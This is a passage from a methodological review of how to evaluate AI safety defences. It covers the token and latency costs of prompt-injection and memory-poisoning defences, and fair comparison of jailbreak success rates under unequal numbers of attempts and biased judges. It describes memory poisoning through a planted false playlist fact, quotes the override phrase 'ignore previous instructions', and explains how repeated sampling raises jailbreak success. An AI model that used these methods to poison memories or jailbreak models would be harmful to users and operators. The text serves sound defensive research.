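CaMeL plans the agent's steps before the agent reads any outside data, then runs the plan in a restricted version of Python. This prevents injected text from changing the plan, but the agent can't adapt its plan to what it finds. In He and colleagues' test, CaMeL used 11.7 times as many tokens as the undefended agent with Gemini and 4.0 times as many with Llama. Their introduction gives a figure of about five times, well below the Gemini result. These figures come from a rival team under a single attack, so they don't establish how many tokens CaMeL uses on clean runs.

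Bhagwatkar and colleagues compare the Sanitizer with CaMeL on utility and ASR, but their comparison has no column for tokens. Both had an ASR of zero on AgentDojo, but CaMeL's benign utility was 53.60%, about 20 points below the Sanitizer's. (The CaMeL figures come from its developers' paper, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce them.)

The Sanitizer's design gives some idea of its overhead, since it makes an extra model call to rewrite each tool output. If a tool returns a 2,000-token document that is nearly all harmless, the Sanitizer reads at least 2,000 tokens and writes almost as many. Four such documents add about 16,000 tokens, plus the Sanitizer's own instructions for each call. A count limited to the main agent would exclude all of these tokens. The Sanitizer probably still adds less overhead than CaMeL on short outputs, but confirming this would require measuring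 both with the same agent and tasks.

Some chatbot defences add overhead for similar reasons. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared eleven defences against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. They found that SmoothLLM and LlamaGuard added the most overhead. SmoothLLM runs several altered copies of each prompt, so it had the largest increase in output tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B, it raised latency and energy use by more than 400%. LlamaGuard has a second model check the answer using a long set of instructions, which mainly adds input tokens. They measured this overhead on ordinary questions, so their results complement He and colleagues' attacked runs but can't be ranked against them.

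The four cost studies have these boundaries:

| Study | Runs | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 560 attacked Workspace runs and 97 clean tasks from all suites, with Qwen3-Max | From the user's request to the final response | Main agent and defence |
| He and colleagues | AgentDojo runs under one attack, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B | Whole pipeline, including auxiliary models | Main agent only |
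| Shi and colleagues | AgentDojo tasks, clean and with poisoned tool descriptions, with GPT-4o-mini | Mean per task in each suite | Total for all tasks |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Ordinary chatbot questions only, with three open models | Latency and energy relative to no defence | Input and output under each defence |

### How to measure latency

Researchers should measure latency from the user's request to the final answer, so that it includes every check, rewrite, retry and tool call. AgentDojo's simulated tools respond almost immediately, while a real web search may take seconds. If real tools added 20 seconds to every clean run, AgentSentry's ratio would fall from 2.22 to 1.56, but the user would still wait about 21 seconds longer than without the defence. Researchers should therefore report the added seconds as well as the ratio.

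Latency measured on one system may not apply to another. AttriGuard multiplied latency by 2.8 with Gemini and 2.9 with Llama in tests by He and colleagues. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-Max, it multiplied latency by only 2.0, from 26.37 seconds to 53.17. The models, tasks and servers all differed, so these results don't show which of them affected the ratio. Researchers using their own machines should specify the graphics processors and software. With a hosted model, they usually can't see the hardware, but they can record the provider, region, model version and dates.

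Batch size and concurrency, the number of requests in progress at once, also affect latency. A server that processes many requests as one batch handles more of them per minute, but each request may take longer. If a safety check takes four seconds and the agent's own step takes five, the check adds no delay when the two can run at the same time on an idle server. On a busy server they compete for the same processors, and the user may wait for both. Testing one request at a time and then at the expected load would show the difference.

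The first few requests are often slow because the server is still loading the model or preparing its software. Researchers should run some warm-up requests and exclude them from the main result, unless real users will regularly face the same delay. Later requests can be unrealistically fast if the provider stores the beginning of a repeated prompt and reuses it. This could particularly favour defences that send nearly the same context several times, so researchers should state whether caching was on. They should also alternate defended and undefended runs of each task, because otherwise heavy traffic at the provider could be mistaken for defence overhead.

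A mean can hide very long delays. Suppose 90 of 100 defended tasks take 22 seconds and the other ten take 180. The mean is 37.8 seconds, almost the same as AgentSentry's clean mean, although no task took close to that long. The median is 22 seconds, and the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of tasks finish, is 180. Zhang, Xu and colleagues give only means, so readers can't tell whether AgentSentry delays every task moderately or a few tasks severely. With 97 clean tasks, the 95th percentile depends on about five of the slowest runs, so it needs replicates to be reliable. Means are still worth reporting because the pooling formula works for them but not for medians or percentiles.

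Providers limit how many requests or tokens a customer may use per minute. When software reaches the limit, it waits and tries again, and the wait counts towards latency. At a limit of 60 calls per minute, the call counts above would allow about 13 undefended clean tasks per minute but only seven with AgentSentry. If a researcher runs many tasks at once, the measured latency might therefore reflect the account's limits more than the defence's speed. Researchers who log these waits separately can report latency with and without them.

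### Tokens, computation or dollars

Token counts don't depend on how busy a server is, so they are the best unit for comparing versions of a defence that use the same model. But they can be a poor guide to delay. In Shi and colleagues' clean runs, Tool-Guard used 1.45 times as many tokens as with no defence but took 3.7 times as long. Progent, which restricts tool calls by policy, used 3.7 times as many tokens but took only 1.1 times as long. A language model can read many input tokens at once but writes its output one token at a time, and a call that depends on an earlier answer has to wait for it, so reports should give input tokens, output tokens and the number of calls separately.

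Computation, measured for example in processor-seconds on specified hardware, is a better unit than tokens when a defence combines models of different sizes. A small classifier uses far less computation per token than a large agent. Computation is also the natural unit for image defences such as DiffPure, which don't use text tokens.

Dollar figures are useful to someone deciding whether to buy or deploy a defence, because they combine the costs of several hosted models. If an auxiliary model costs a tenth as much per token as the agent, 10,000 auxiliary tokens cost the same as 1,000 agent tokens. Adding the two counts would therefore overstate the defence's cost, and leaving out the auxiliary tokens would understate it. But prices change, so a dollar figure needs a date, the price of each model and the token counts.

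### When blocking makes a defence look fast

A defence can lower average latency by ending tasks early. In He and colleagues' test with Gemini, the agent was 42% faster and used 65% fewer tokens with PIGuard, a classifier that filters injections, than with no defence. But it completed only 11.00% of user tasks, down from 33.22%. Dividing tokens by the fraction of tasks completed shows that the agent used slightly more tokens per completed task with PIGuard (about 40,600) than without it (about 38,300), even before counting the classifier's own computation.

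This also weakens Zhang, Chen and colleagues' suggestion to use a perplexity filter as a low-overhead default for general-purpose assistants. The filter rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. Assistants with the filter fully refused 43% to 45% of ordinary questions, compared with 2% to 3% without it. These questions came from the same collection that Zhang, Chen and colleagues used to measure overhead. Since a refusal usually takes fewer tokens than an answer, some of the filter's low overhead may come from these refusals.

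A defence can save tokens without making the agent fail. In Shi and colleagues' clean runs, a tool filter cut the token count from 0.84 million to 0.49 million, which shorter prompts could explain if the agent still had every tool it needed. But when Zhang, Xu and colleagues used a tool filter with Qwen3-Max, the agent completed only 6.19% of clean tasks.

AgentSentry also tests a version of its defence that stops at the first alarm instead of cleaning the data and continuing. Neither version let any of the 560 attacks succeed, but the blocking version completed only 55.36% of user tasks, compared with 92.32% for the full version, a loss of 207 tasks. The blocking version would probably have had lower average latency, because it skips the remaining work.

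It would be fairer to time the defended and undefended agents on the tasks that both complete, and to report their completion rates as well. If each agent were timed on its own successes, a defence that blocked all the long tasks could look faster simply because only short ones were timed.

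## Memory-poisoning defences: measuring cost with no attack present

*The Price of Safety*, a September 2026 preprint by Bhowmik, tests four defences against memory poisoning using only clean runs, which papers about stopping attacks usually treat as a side check. In the corrected version, none of the defences causes a detectable loss of accuracy, and they add between 0% and 4.5% to the agent's token use. An earlier version reported a 4.4-point loss of accuracy for one defence, but most of that loss came from a change of model.

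### How memory poisoning works

Many agents save facts from a conversation in a long-term memory and look them up in later sessions. In memory poisoning, an attacker inserts a false statement or hidden instruction into that memory. The agent can then retrieve it whenever someone asks a related question, even long after the attack.

The attack can be as simple as planting a false fact. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) gives the example of a user with 20 Spotify playlists and a planted memory that puts the number at 15. When statements like this made up 1.2% of the stored memories, accuracy on a test of long-term memory fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. The memory software's filter caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test, but it blocked none of the 360 planted memories. They contained no instructions, and a filter can't tell from the text alone that 15 is the wrong number.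 *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), which covers a wider range of attacks, also found that existing prompt-injection defences only partly protect against memory poisoning.

Developers have therefore built defences specifically for memory. These defences process every message or every lookup, so they can do harm even when there is no attack.

### The four defences

Bhowmik wrote minimal versions of four published defence ideas. Three act when the agent stores something in memory, and the fourth, a reranker, acts when the agent looks something up. A turn is one message in the conversation.

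| Defence | What it does | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | Blocks any turn that matches one of eight patterns, such as "ignore previous instructions" | None |
| Provenance checking | Blocks any turn that didn't come from the user | None |
| Anomaly detection | Asks a language model whether the turn is suspicious, and blocks it if so | One per turn |
| Reranker | Asks a language model whether to trust or drop each of the ten memories retrieved for a question | Ten per question |

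Despite its name, the reranker only removes memories. The model judges each memory alone, without the question or the message it came from. It does this each time the agent retrieves the memory, so the same harmless memory can go missing from many answers.

### One change at a time

The questions come from LoCoMo, a collection of ten long conversations with questions about their content. To limit the expense, Bhowmik used only the first 150 turns of the first five conversations. This removed the evidence for most questions, leaving 266 of 999 answerable. He excluded the rest because no agent could answer them, with or without a defence. A cap of 75 questions per conversation then reduced the 266 to 255. For 55 of these, the correct response is to say that the conversation doesn't contain the answer. The other 200, the core questions, measure ordinary accuracy, as benign utility does in AgentDojo.

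The experiment compared six conditions: no defence, each of four defences alone, and all four together. Each condition had three runs on each of five conversations, making 90 runs in total. The memory software, retrieval method, answering instructions and judge stayed the same. The agent and the two model-based defences were meant to use the same Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, throughout. The judge, a model from another company, agreed with hand grading on 23 of 24 trial answers.

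### Three measures of cost

The paired accuracy change compares the defended and undefended agents on the same questions. Suppose the undefended agent answers a question correctly in two of three replicates, and the defended agent in one. By majority vote, their scores are 1 and 0, so the change for that question is −1. Bhowmik averages the changes within each conversation and then averages the five conversations equally. For the reranker, the earlier version had

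(−4.5 − 13.2 + 0.0 + 6.1 − 10.5) / 5 = −4.4 points

Pairing matters here because the undefended agent's accuracy ranged from 50.5% to 81.3% across the conversations. If the two agents had answered different questions, a gap of a few points would have been weak evidence that the defence affected accuracy.

Token overhead is the number of tokens the defence uses, divided by the number the undefended agent uses. In the earlier version, the undefended agent used 24.6 million tokens. The reranker's overhead was 2.7%, which implies about 0.66 million:

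0.66 / 24.6 = 2.7%

Bhowmik labelled every model call by purpose, so he could count the defence's tokens directly. Subtracting the total without a defence from the total with one would have misled him, because the agent's own token use also varied. With provenance checking, the agent used 21.4 million tokens for its own work, 13% fewer than without a defence, although provenance checking had blocked nothing and called no model.

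The ratio also depends on how people use the agent. The reranker's 7,650 checks used about 87 tokens each, a tiny amount compared with the tokens used to store 2,250 turns. Someone who stores little and asks a lot would probably see a higher overhead. Bhowmik chose tokens over latency as the measure because waits at the provider's rate limits inflated the times, but ten extra calls per question could still cause a noticeable delay.

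The false quarantine rate is the fraction of a defence's decisions that block a turn or drop a memory when there is no attack. The reranker dropped a memory in 756 of its 7,650 decisions in the earlier version:

756 / 7,650 = 9.9%

This rate doesn't show how many questions are affected. If an agent retrieves ten memories for each of ten questions and the reranker drops ten of the 100, the rate is 10% whether one question loses all ten of its memories or each question loses one. Bhowmik therefore also reports the share of questions that lost at least one memory, which was 45% in the earlier version.

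### The 4.4-point loss and its correction

The earlier version had these results. The mean of the replicates is a new calculation from its published figures.

| Defence | Accuracy change by majority vote | 95% interval | Mean change over three replicates (calculated) | Token overhead | False quarantine rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | +1.8 | −1.7 to +5.6 | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Provenance checking | +1.9 | −2.2 to +6.0 | −0.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
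| Anomaly detection | +3.1 | −0.9 to +7.1 | +1.2 | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Reranker | −4.4 | −9.0 to −0.05 | −7.4 | 2.7% | 9.9% |
| All four | −3.1 | −7.4 to +1.0 | −4.6 | 4.1% | 8.9% |

Only the reranker's interval excluded zero, and it did so narrowly. With the reranker, 17 core questions changed from right to wrong and seven from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 6% of the time. Bhowmik called the size of the effect borderline but trusted its direction, because accuracy had fallen in all six replicates that included the reranker (three with the reranker alone and three with all four defences).

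But the reranker had run on a different model from the undefended baseline. An undefended agent on that other model scored 2.9 points below the original baseline, which splits the loss into two parts:

−4.4 = −2.9 (change of model, no defence) − 1.5 (reranker added, same model)

A loss of 1.5 points is well within the noise of this experiment. In the corrected version, measured accuracy is 0.6 points higher with the reranker, so there is no sign of a loss.

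The replicates couldn't have exposed this mistake, because each one repeated the same change of model. They made the loss look more reliable than it was, much as rerunning DeepSec's faulty FGSM would have made a wrong result more precise. Pairing the questions didn't help either, because each pair differed in both the model and the defence. The earlier text stated that using one model ruled out this kind of confusion. Researchers can guard against it by logging the model's name for every call.

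Changing the model can affect how many memories an agent stores, as well as the quality of its answers. Before the main experiment, Bhowmik tried a larger Gemini model, and the agent stored 82 memories from one conversation and 67 from another. With the smaller model and a higher limit on output length, it stored 309 and 282. Only four of the 300 storage calls had come close to the old limit, so truncated output seems unlikely to explain the difference. The software never reported an error, and Bhowmik couldn't find the cause because he hadn't saved the outputs.

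### Memories withheld without a loss of accuracy

In the corrected version, the reranker withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions, compared with 45% before. The model that answers the questions also decides which memories to trust, so changing the model probably affected those decisions too.

An accuracy change of +0.6 points doesn't mean that the reranker's decisions were good. Bhowmik read 50 randomly chosen memories that the reranker had dropped in the earlier runs, without knowing whether the agent had answered correctly. He found a reasonable ground for distrust in only two. Of the rest, 17 were relevant to the question and 31 were unrelated. In four of the 17 cases, the agent answered incorrectly while the undefended agent had answered correctly.

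Most drops were therefore mistakes that didn't matter for the question asked. They could matter more to an agent whose memory holds only one record of each fact, or that must combine several records to answer a question. Bhowmik suggests giving the reranker the question and the original message, but he hasn't tested this, and it would use more tokens.

### Defences that never fired

In the earlier runs, sanitisation, provenance checking and anomaly detection each checked 2,250 turns and blocked none. Provenance checking could not have blocked any, because LoCoMo doesn't record where a turn came from and the software treated every turn as the user's. All three conditions were effectively extra runs of the undefended agent, so any difference from the baseline is noise.

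The noise was considerable. In one conversation, the defences that never fired scored up to 9 points above the baseline, a difference of three out of 33 core questions. The undefended agent's accuracy also varied between runs, even at temperature 0. Averaged over the five conversations, it was 65.1%, 69.5% and 64.4% in the three replicates. Rerunning the same conversation changed the number of stored memories by up to 34.

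Anomaly detection has an apparent gain of 4.7 points in the corrected version. Bhowmik rightly doesn't count this as a benefit, because the detector can change an answer only by keeping a turn out of memory, and it had blocked none of the 2,250 harmless turns it checked in the earlier runs.

Such a gain can look convincing for two reasons. All the defences share one baseline, so a baseline that is low by chance makes every defence look good. Majority voting can also exaggerate small differences, because a question answered correctly in two of three runs scores 1 and a question answered correctly in one scores 0. In the earlier results, all three defences that never fired gained about 2 to 3 points by majority vote, but averaging the runs gives changes of 0.0, −0.2 and +1.2 points. The average is also closer to the accuracy a user would get, since users normally ask a question once.

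The 95% intervals show how much the result might change with a different sample of questions. They include variation between runs only through the majority vote, so an interval could exclude zero even for a defence that did nothing.

Results on the 55 questions without an answer show how easily a single run can mislead. In the earlier version's first replicate, correct refusals to answer fell by 4.4 points with the reranker, but in the other two they changed by +1.2 and 0.0 points. With sanitisation, they fell by 5.6 points in one replicate, even though sanitisation never fired. An early scoring program exaggerated sanitisation's effect because it recognised only a short list of refusal phrases. It put sanitisation 6.7 points below the baseline on average, and correcting the wrongly scored answers reduced the gap to 2.3 points.

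An experimenter testing a defence that does fire can make the same check by running the undefended agent as two separate conditions. If the two conditions differ by four points, a four-point difference between the defended and undefended agents isn't good evidence that the defence lowers performance.

### Limits

Bhowmik is the only author and did all the hand labelling. His sample is small, and the intervals in the earlier version extend roughly 4 points either side of the estimate, so a real loss of one or two points could easily go unnoticed. With five conversations, a test that treats each conversation as one observation can't give a p-value below 0.0625, even if accuracy falls in all five.

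*We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) found errors in the answers to 99 of the test set's 1,540 questions, or 6.4%. These errors affect the defended and undefended agents equally, so they shouldn't make a harmless defence appear to lower the score. But they can hide a real drop, because if the undefended agent's correct answer is marked wrong, the score on that question can't fall when a defence withholds the memory needed to answer it.

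The model was hosted and not pinned to a fixed version, so the provider could change it and a rerun might give different numbers. The defences are also much simpler than those a developer would probably deploy. Because the experiment had no attacks, it can't show whether any of the defences is worth even a small downside. Sanitisation had no downside on ordinary conversations, but its eight patterns wouldn't catch the false playlist count either.

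### When provenance and read-time defences do have a cost

Provenance checking gives very different results when the test includes varied sources. Karunanidhi's software ranks memories by a weighted sum of their similarity to the question and the trust placed in their source. At the default weight, trust made no detectable difference, because it could overcome a similarity gap of at most 0.175, while the planted memories' similarity was 0.32 higher because their wording imitated that of the questions. A higher weight raised accuracy from 31.7% to 70.0% on a collection where most untrusted material was harmless. But when the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the ranking removed all the evidence for all 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4.2%. An agent that gets most of its information from web pages would face this problem, and no number of replicates on LoCoMo would have revealed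 it.

Another read-time defence, *A-MemGuard*, compares the reasoning that a language model derives from related memories and drops the memories that don't fit. Its developers report that it cuts attack success rates by over 95% with a "minimal utility cost". Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks*, found a larger performance loss on ordinary inputs. The defence scored 33.3%, compared with 40.6% for a small language model that managed the memory without special training. Their score counts an answer only if it is correct and the agent received all the evidence for it, so withholding memories can lower the score even if the answers stay correct. Some of that loss would not show up in Bhowmik's accuracy measure.

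The 7.3-point gap reflects more than the filter, because A-MemGuard also stores every turn, while the model in the comparison decides what to store. A closer baseline would store every turn and filter none of the memories it retrieves. Zhao and colleagues ran such a system on three other sets of ordinary questions, where it averaged 70.6%, well above A-MemGuard and the untrained manager. The drop in score attributed to the filter would probably be larger against that baseline.

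## Comparing two jailbreak methods with unequal numbers of attempts

Researchers usually compare jailbreaks, which get a chatbot to answer requests it should refuse, by their attack success rate (ASR) on the same model and requests. If one method gets more tries at each request, the comparison has the same flaw as Bhowmik's first reranker result, because two things differ at once, here the method and the number of tries.

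Chouldechova and colleagues reanalysed an unequal comparison from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for an established one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). But they used the best of 392 responses to each request for Generation Exploitation and a single response for GCG.

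### The best of 392 against one

Generation Exploitation draws eight responses under each of 49 model settings, 392 in total. A scoring model picks the most promising response, and a separate judge decides whether it succeeded. GCG works through 500 versions of the request and draws one response to the last version. The same judge assesses that response.

The 89% therefore estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 31% estimates how often one response does. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. If each response to a request had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time, so a method can have a very high ASR on a model that refuses almost every time.

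A fairer test would take 392 of GCG's 500 versions, draw one response to each, and count a success if any response worked. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest this comparison but don't report running it. Generation Exploitation may still be the better method, but the two published figures can't establish that.

### Three rates from one attack

Suppose each response to a request has a chance *p* of success, and an attacker draws *k* responses independently. The expected fraction of successful responses is *p*. The chance that all *k* fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times, and at least one succeeds in every other case. The chance that all *k* succeed is *p* multiplied by itself *k* times. For *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 10, the three rates are

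average success = *p* = 30%

at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* = 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97.2%

success every time = *p*^*k* = 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.0006%

A paper could call any of these the attack success rate. In tests of coding models and agents, the last two have separate names, pass@k and pass^k, which the guide *Pass@k vs Pass^k* explains. Papers on jailbreaks are less consistent. Chouldechova and colleagues found that "Top-1" sometimes means that at least one attempt on a request succeeded, and sometimes means the success rate of the single prompt template that worked best over all requests. The second figure is usually lower, for the same reason that an image classifier keeps more accuracy under the strongest single attack than under the strongest attack on each image.

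### Why the average isn't enough

The formulas apply to one request at a time. As with the two random defences in the section on diffusion purification, sets of requests with the same average can give very different results over ten attempts:

| | Average success | At least once in ten | Every time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds in 30% of responses | 30% | 97.2% | 0.0006% |
| Half the requests succeed in 60% of responses, half never | 30% | 50.0% | 0.3% |
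| Three requests in ten always succeed, the rest never | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Putting the 30% average into the formulas gives the first row in all three cases. For at-least-once success, this mistake makes the rate too high, unless every request has the same chance of success, in which case the rate is correct. The right method is to calculate the rate for each request and then average the results.

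Real attacks vary a lot in this way. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, generated 384 attacks with GPT-4o and sent each one 50 times to a simulated application. Many attacks almost never worked, while others worked fairly often. A single-try ASR estimates the average of these rates but can't show how much they vary.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined jailbreak results on 159 requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt fails fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. For most models, the average of this chance over all requests fell much more slowly, because a few requests had such low success rates that even a very large number of attempts was likely to fail.

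If researchers know how the chance of success varies across requests, they can forecast the effect of more attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a distribution of success chances to 100 attempts per request and used it to predict the share of requests on which at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. But Feng, Liu and colleagues assumed that attempts on a request are independent and equally likely to succeed, and their fitted distribution applies only to that set of requests, attack, model and judge.

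Real attempts can break this assumption in several ways:

- At temperature 0, repeated attempts give nearly the same answer, so ten tries are worth little more than one.
- Many jailbreaks revise the prompt after each refusal, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed.
- A provider may suspend the account after a few attempts, in which case the remaining ones can't succeed at all.
- The settings may change between attempts, as in Generation Exploitation. Each setting then has its own value of *p*, and the formula has to multiply the separate chances of failure.

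In such cases it is safer to run the whole procedure with *k* attempts and count the successes. When attempts are independent, saved results are enough. If *c* of *n* saved responses to a request succeeded, the chance that a random selection of *k* includes a success is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With one success in 49 responses, this gives 20.4% for ten attempts. Putting *p* = 1/49 into the earlier formula gives 18.6%, which is slightly too low on average. Researchers who save the judge's verdict on every response therefore let others recalculate the ASR for any smaller number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing logs weren't detailed enough.

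### What the new runs found

Chouldechova and colleagues used the 100 requests from Huang and colleagues and sampled 49 responses per request under each of the 49 settings. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the single-response attack success rate (ASR) stayed near 20% under most settings and changed noticeably only at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 ASR, which counts a request as a success if any of its 49 responses succeeded, rose with temperature.

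The best-of-49 rate can rise while the single-response rate stays flat because temperature changes how successes are spread across requests. Suppose 20 of 100 requests always succeed at a low temperature and the other 80 never do. Both rates are then 20%. If a higher temperature lowers the first group's chance of success per try to 80% and raises the second group's to 5%, the single-response rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate rises to about 94%. In the real results, too, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, but fewer had practically no chance.

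Huang and colleagues concluded that some settings make models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues instead attribute the higher ASR to combining varied responses with a large number of attempts. Their evidence is good for the 13B model, but on the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the single-response ASR rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings themselves seem to matter there too.

### Asking the plain request again

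Extra attempts raise the attack success rate (ASR) even without a jailbreak. In a comparison of 17 jailbreaks on eight models, Chu and colleagues gave each jailbreak about 50 attempts at each request but sent the plain request only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the ASR was 31% for the plain requests, 88% ± 4 for the best jailbreak and below 60% for most of the others. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each at temperature 2.0, at least one response succeeded for 83% of them.

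With 160 requests, the standard error on 83% is about 3 points, so the gap between 83% and 88% could easily be due to chance. The two figures also came from different judges. At a temperature as high as 2.0, some responses are probably incoherent, and a judge may mistake them for successes. Still, the comparison makes it plausible that most of the best jailbreak's advantage over a single plain request came from extra attempts.

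However, it is weak evidence about safety, because Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the 160 requests weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities, might violate it for seven and wouldn't violate it for two. Including requests that any method can get answered also makes the methods look more alike than they are.

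Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeated the idea with 50 more clearly harmful requests. They sent each one unchanged to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times at temperature 0.8, the default of the software they used. In their main experiment, where the model answered each plain request once, none of the 50 succeeded under any of three judges. With 100 responses per request, the results were:

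| How the response was judged | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| No stock refusal phrase in the response | 100% |
| A trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B, a language model, scoring against written criteria | 50% |
| Informal reading by one of the researchers | about 42% |

Even the lowest figure is far from zero, so a single refusal is poor evidence that a model will keep refusing. But the 50% means only that 25 requests had at least one success each. Anywhere from 25 to 2,500 of the 5,000 responses could have succeeded, so the success rate per response could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50%. Nguyen and colleagues ran the experiment only once and didn't check the Qwen3 judge against independent labels.

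One recommendation is to test plain requests both once and with the same settings and number of attempts as the jailbreak. Suppose plain requests succeed 10% of the time with one attempt and 35% with five, while a jailbreak with five attempts reaches 50%. Compared with a single plain request, the jailbreak appears to add 40 points, but 25 of those come from repeated attempts. This repeated-sampling baseline takes little extra work because it needs no attack software.

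### When the judge is biased

Equal numbers of attempts aren't enough if the judge makes different errors on different systems. A judge's true positive rate is the fraction of real successes that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate, here, is the fraction of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. For one response per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula

expected ASR = true positive rate × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

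where the true rate is the fraction of attacks that really succeed. They give an example of two systems that are equally vulnerable but get different scores. The judge's error rates below follow from the figures they state.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate (calculated) | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate (calculated) | 16% | 30% |
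| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

System B looks much less safe, even though the judge is equally accurate on both systems, because its errors lead it to undercount successful attacks on System A and overcount them on System B. Testing more requests wouldn't remove this bias. Random variation in a judge's verdicts is a separate problem, which averaging can reduce.

If researchers know both error rates, they can rearrange the formula to correct the ASR:

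true rate = (ASR − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

For System B, this is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 50%. The error rates have to come from responses that people have labelled reliably, with separate samples for each system and jailbreak. A correction based on the judge's average error rates would leave the two systems at least 14 points apart. The formula is also unreliable when the two error rates are close, because small mistakes in estimating them then have a large effect.

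The choice of judge can reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test of one jailbreak on two Anthropic models. A rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT-based judge gave 64% and 36%, respectively. At least one judge must have made large errors, unless they used different definitions of success.

Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger gap for a jailbreak that translates requests into other languages. Across three models, the judge that looks for refusal phrases classified 144 of 150 cases as successes, while Qwen3-30B classified only 4 as successes. The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which doesn't help the attacker but contains no refusal phrase.

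More attempts also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses and its errors are independent, it has a 39.5% chance of accepting at least one of 50 responses from a model that never complies. With 392 responses, the chance rises to 98%. A judge that is accurate enough for single responses can therefore be too inaccurate for measuring an at-least-once success rate.

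Generation Exploitation partly avoids this, because its judge evaluates only the response that the scoring model picked. But Huang and colleagues trained the scoring model in the same way as the judge, so it may tend to pick responses that the judge misclassifies. Chouldechova and colleagues found that ASR was only modestly higher when the judge made the selection. This suggests that the scoring model and the judge mostly agree, but it doesn't show that either is accurate.

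### Matching the counting rule to the attacker

The choice among the three rates should depend on the threat model, particularly on how many tries the attacker gets and how many successes they need.

| Attacker | Suitable rate |
|---|---|
| Gets one try, for example with an instruction that an agent will read only once | Average success |
| Can try repeatedly and needs only one success | At least one success in *k* attempts |
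| Needs every attempt to work, for example in an automated task with ten steps | Success every time |
| Publishes one prompt template for other people to use | Success rate of the best single template, measured on new requests |

The last row specifies new requests because a template chosen for its results on one set will usually do worse on another. The at-least-once rate assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. This is easy for someone who wants an insulting message, but much harder for someone who wants technical instructions and doesn't know enough to check them.

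Feng and colleagues argue that the at-least-once rate over a large number of attempts measures real risk more faithfully, because attackers can automate thousands of tries. This is a good argument when attackers are persistent, and in that case the 89% for Generation Exploitation is more informative about Llama 2's safety than a single-response rate would be. But it doesn't justify comparing the 89% with GCG's 31%, because a persistent attacker could also give GCG more attempts.

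Rankings can also depend on the number of attempts allowed, even when it is the same for every method. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 jailbreaks with equal numbers of queries to the target model. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had a higher ASR than Best-of-N after five queries (60.5% against 43.5%) but a lower one after 100 (91.5% against 96.0%). Feng and colleagues found a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini by the 15th attempt. Researchers should therefore plot ASR against the number of attempts, as Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting it against the size of the change to an image.

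Changing the number of attempts can also change other parts of a comparison. Nguyen and colleagues first allowed the DeepInception method one response and a rewriting method up to 25, and the rewriting method led by 64% to 32%. When they allowed each method up to five responses, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. But they had also cut the rewriting method from five separate searches to one, which gave it fewer starting points, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the reversal came from the number of responses alone.

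For jailbreaks that take several messages, researchers also have to define what counts as one attempt. *MT-JailBench* (2026) allowed at most three retries per turn and ten interactions in total, with no restarts. Under these limits, ASR fell substantially for three of the methods tested because they depended on backtracking or starting again.

A reasonable objection to a common limit is that it can force a method to work in a way its designers never intended. For that reason, *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) keeps each method's published settings and plots ASR against the average number of tokens used. This works well for checking whether a published result can be repeated. But readers who want to know which method is better must weigh a higher ASR against the use of more tokens, unless one method has a higher ASR and uses fewer tokens.

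### What to count as the cost of an attack

The number of responses is only one part of what an attack costs. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, GCG ran for 250 steps with 512 candidates per step, or 128,000 candidates, before drawing the one response that counted. By responses alone, that is the same as asking a plain question once. A useful report gives several costs separately:

| Cost | What to report |
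|---|---|
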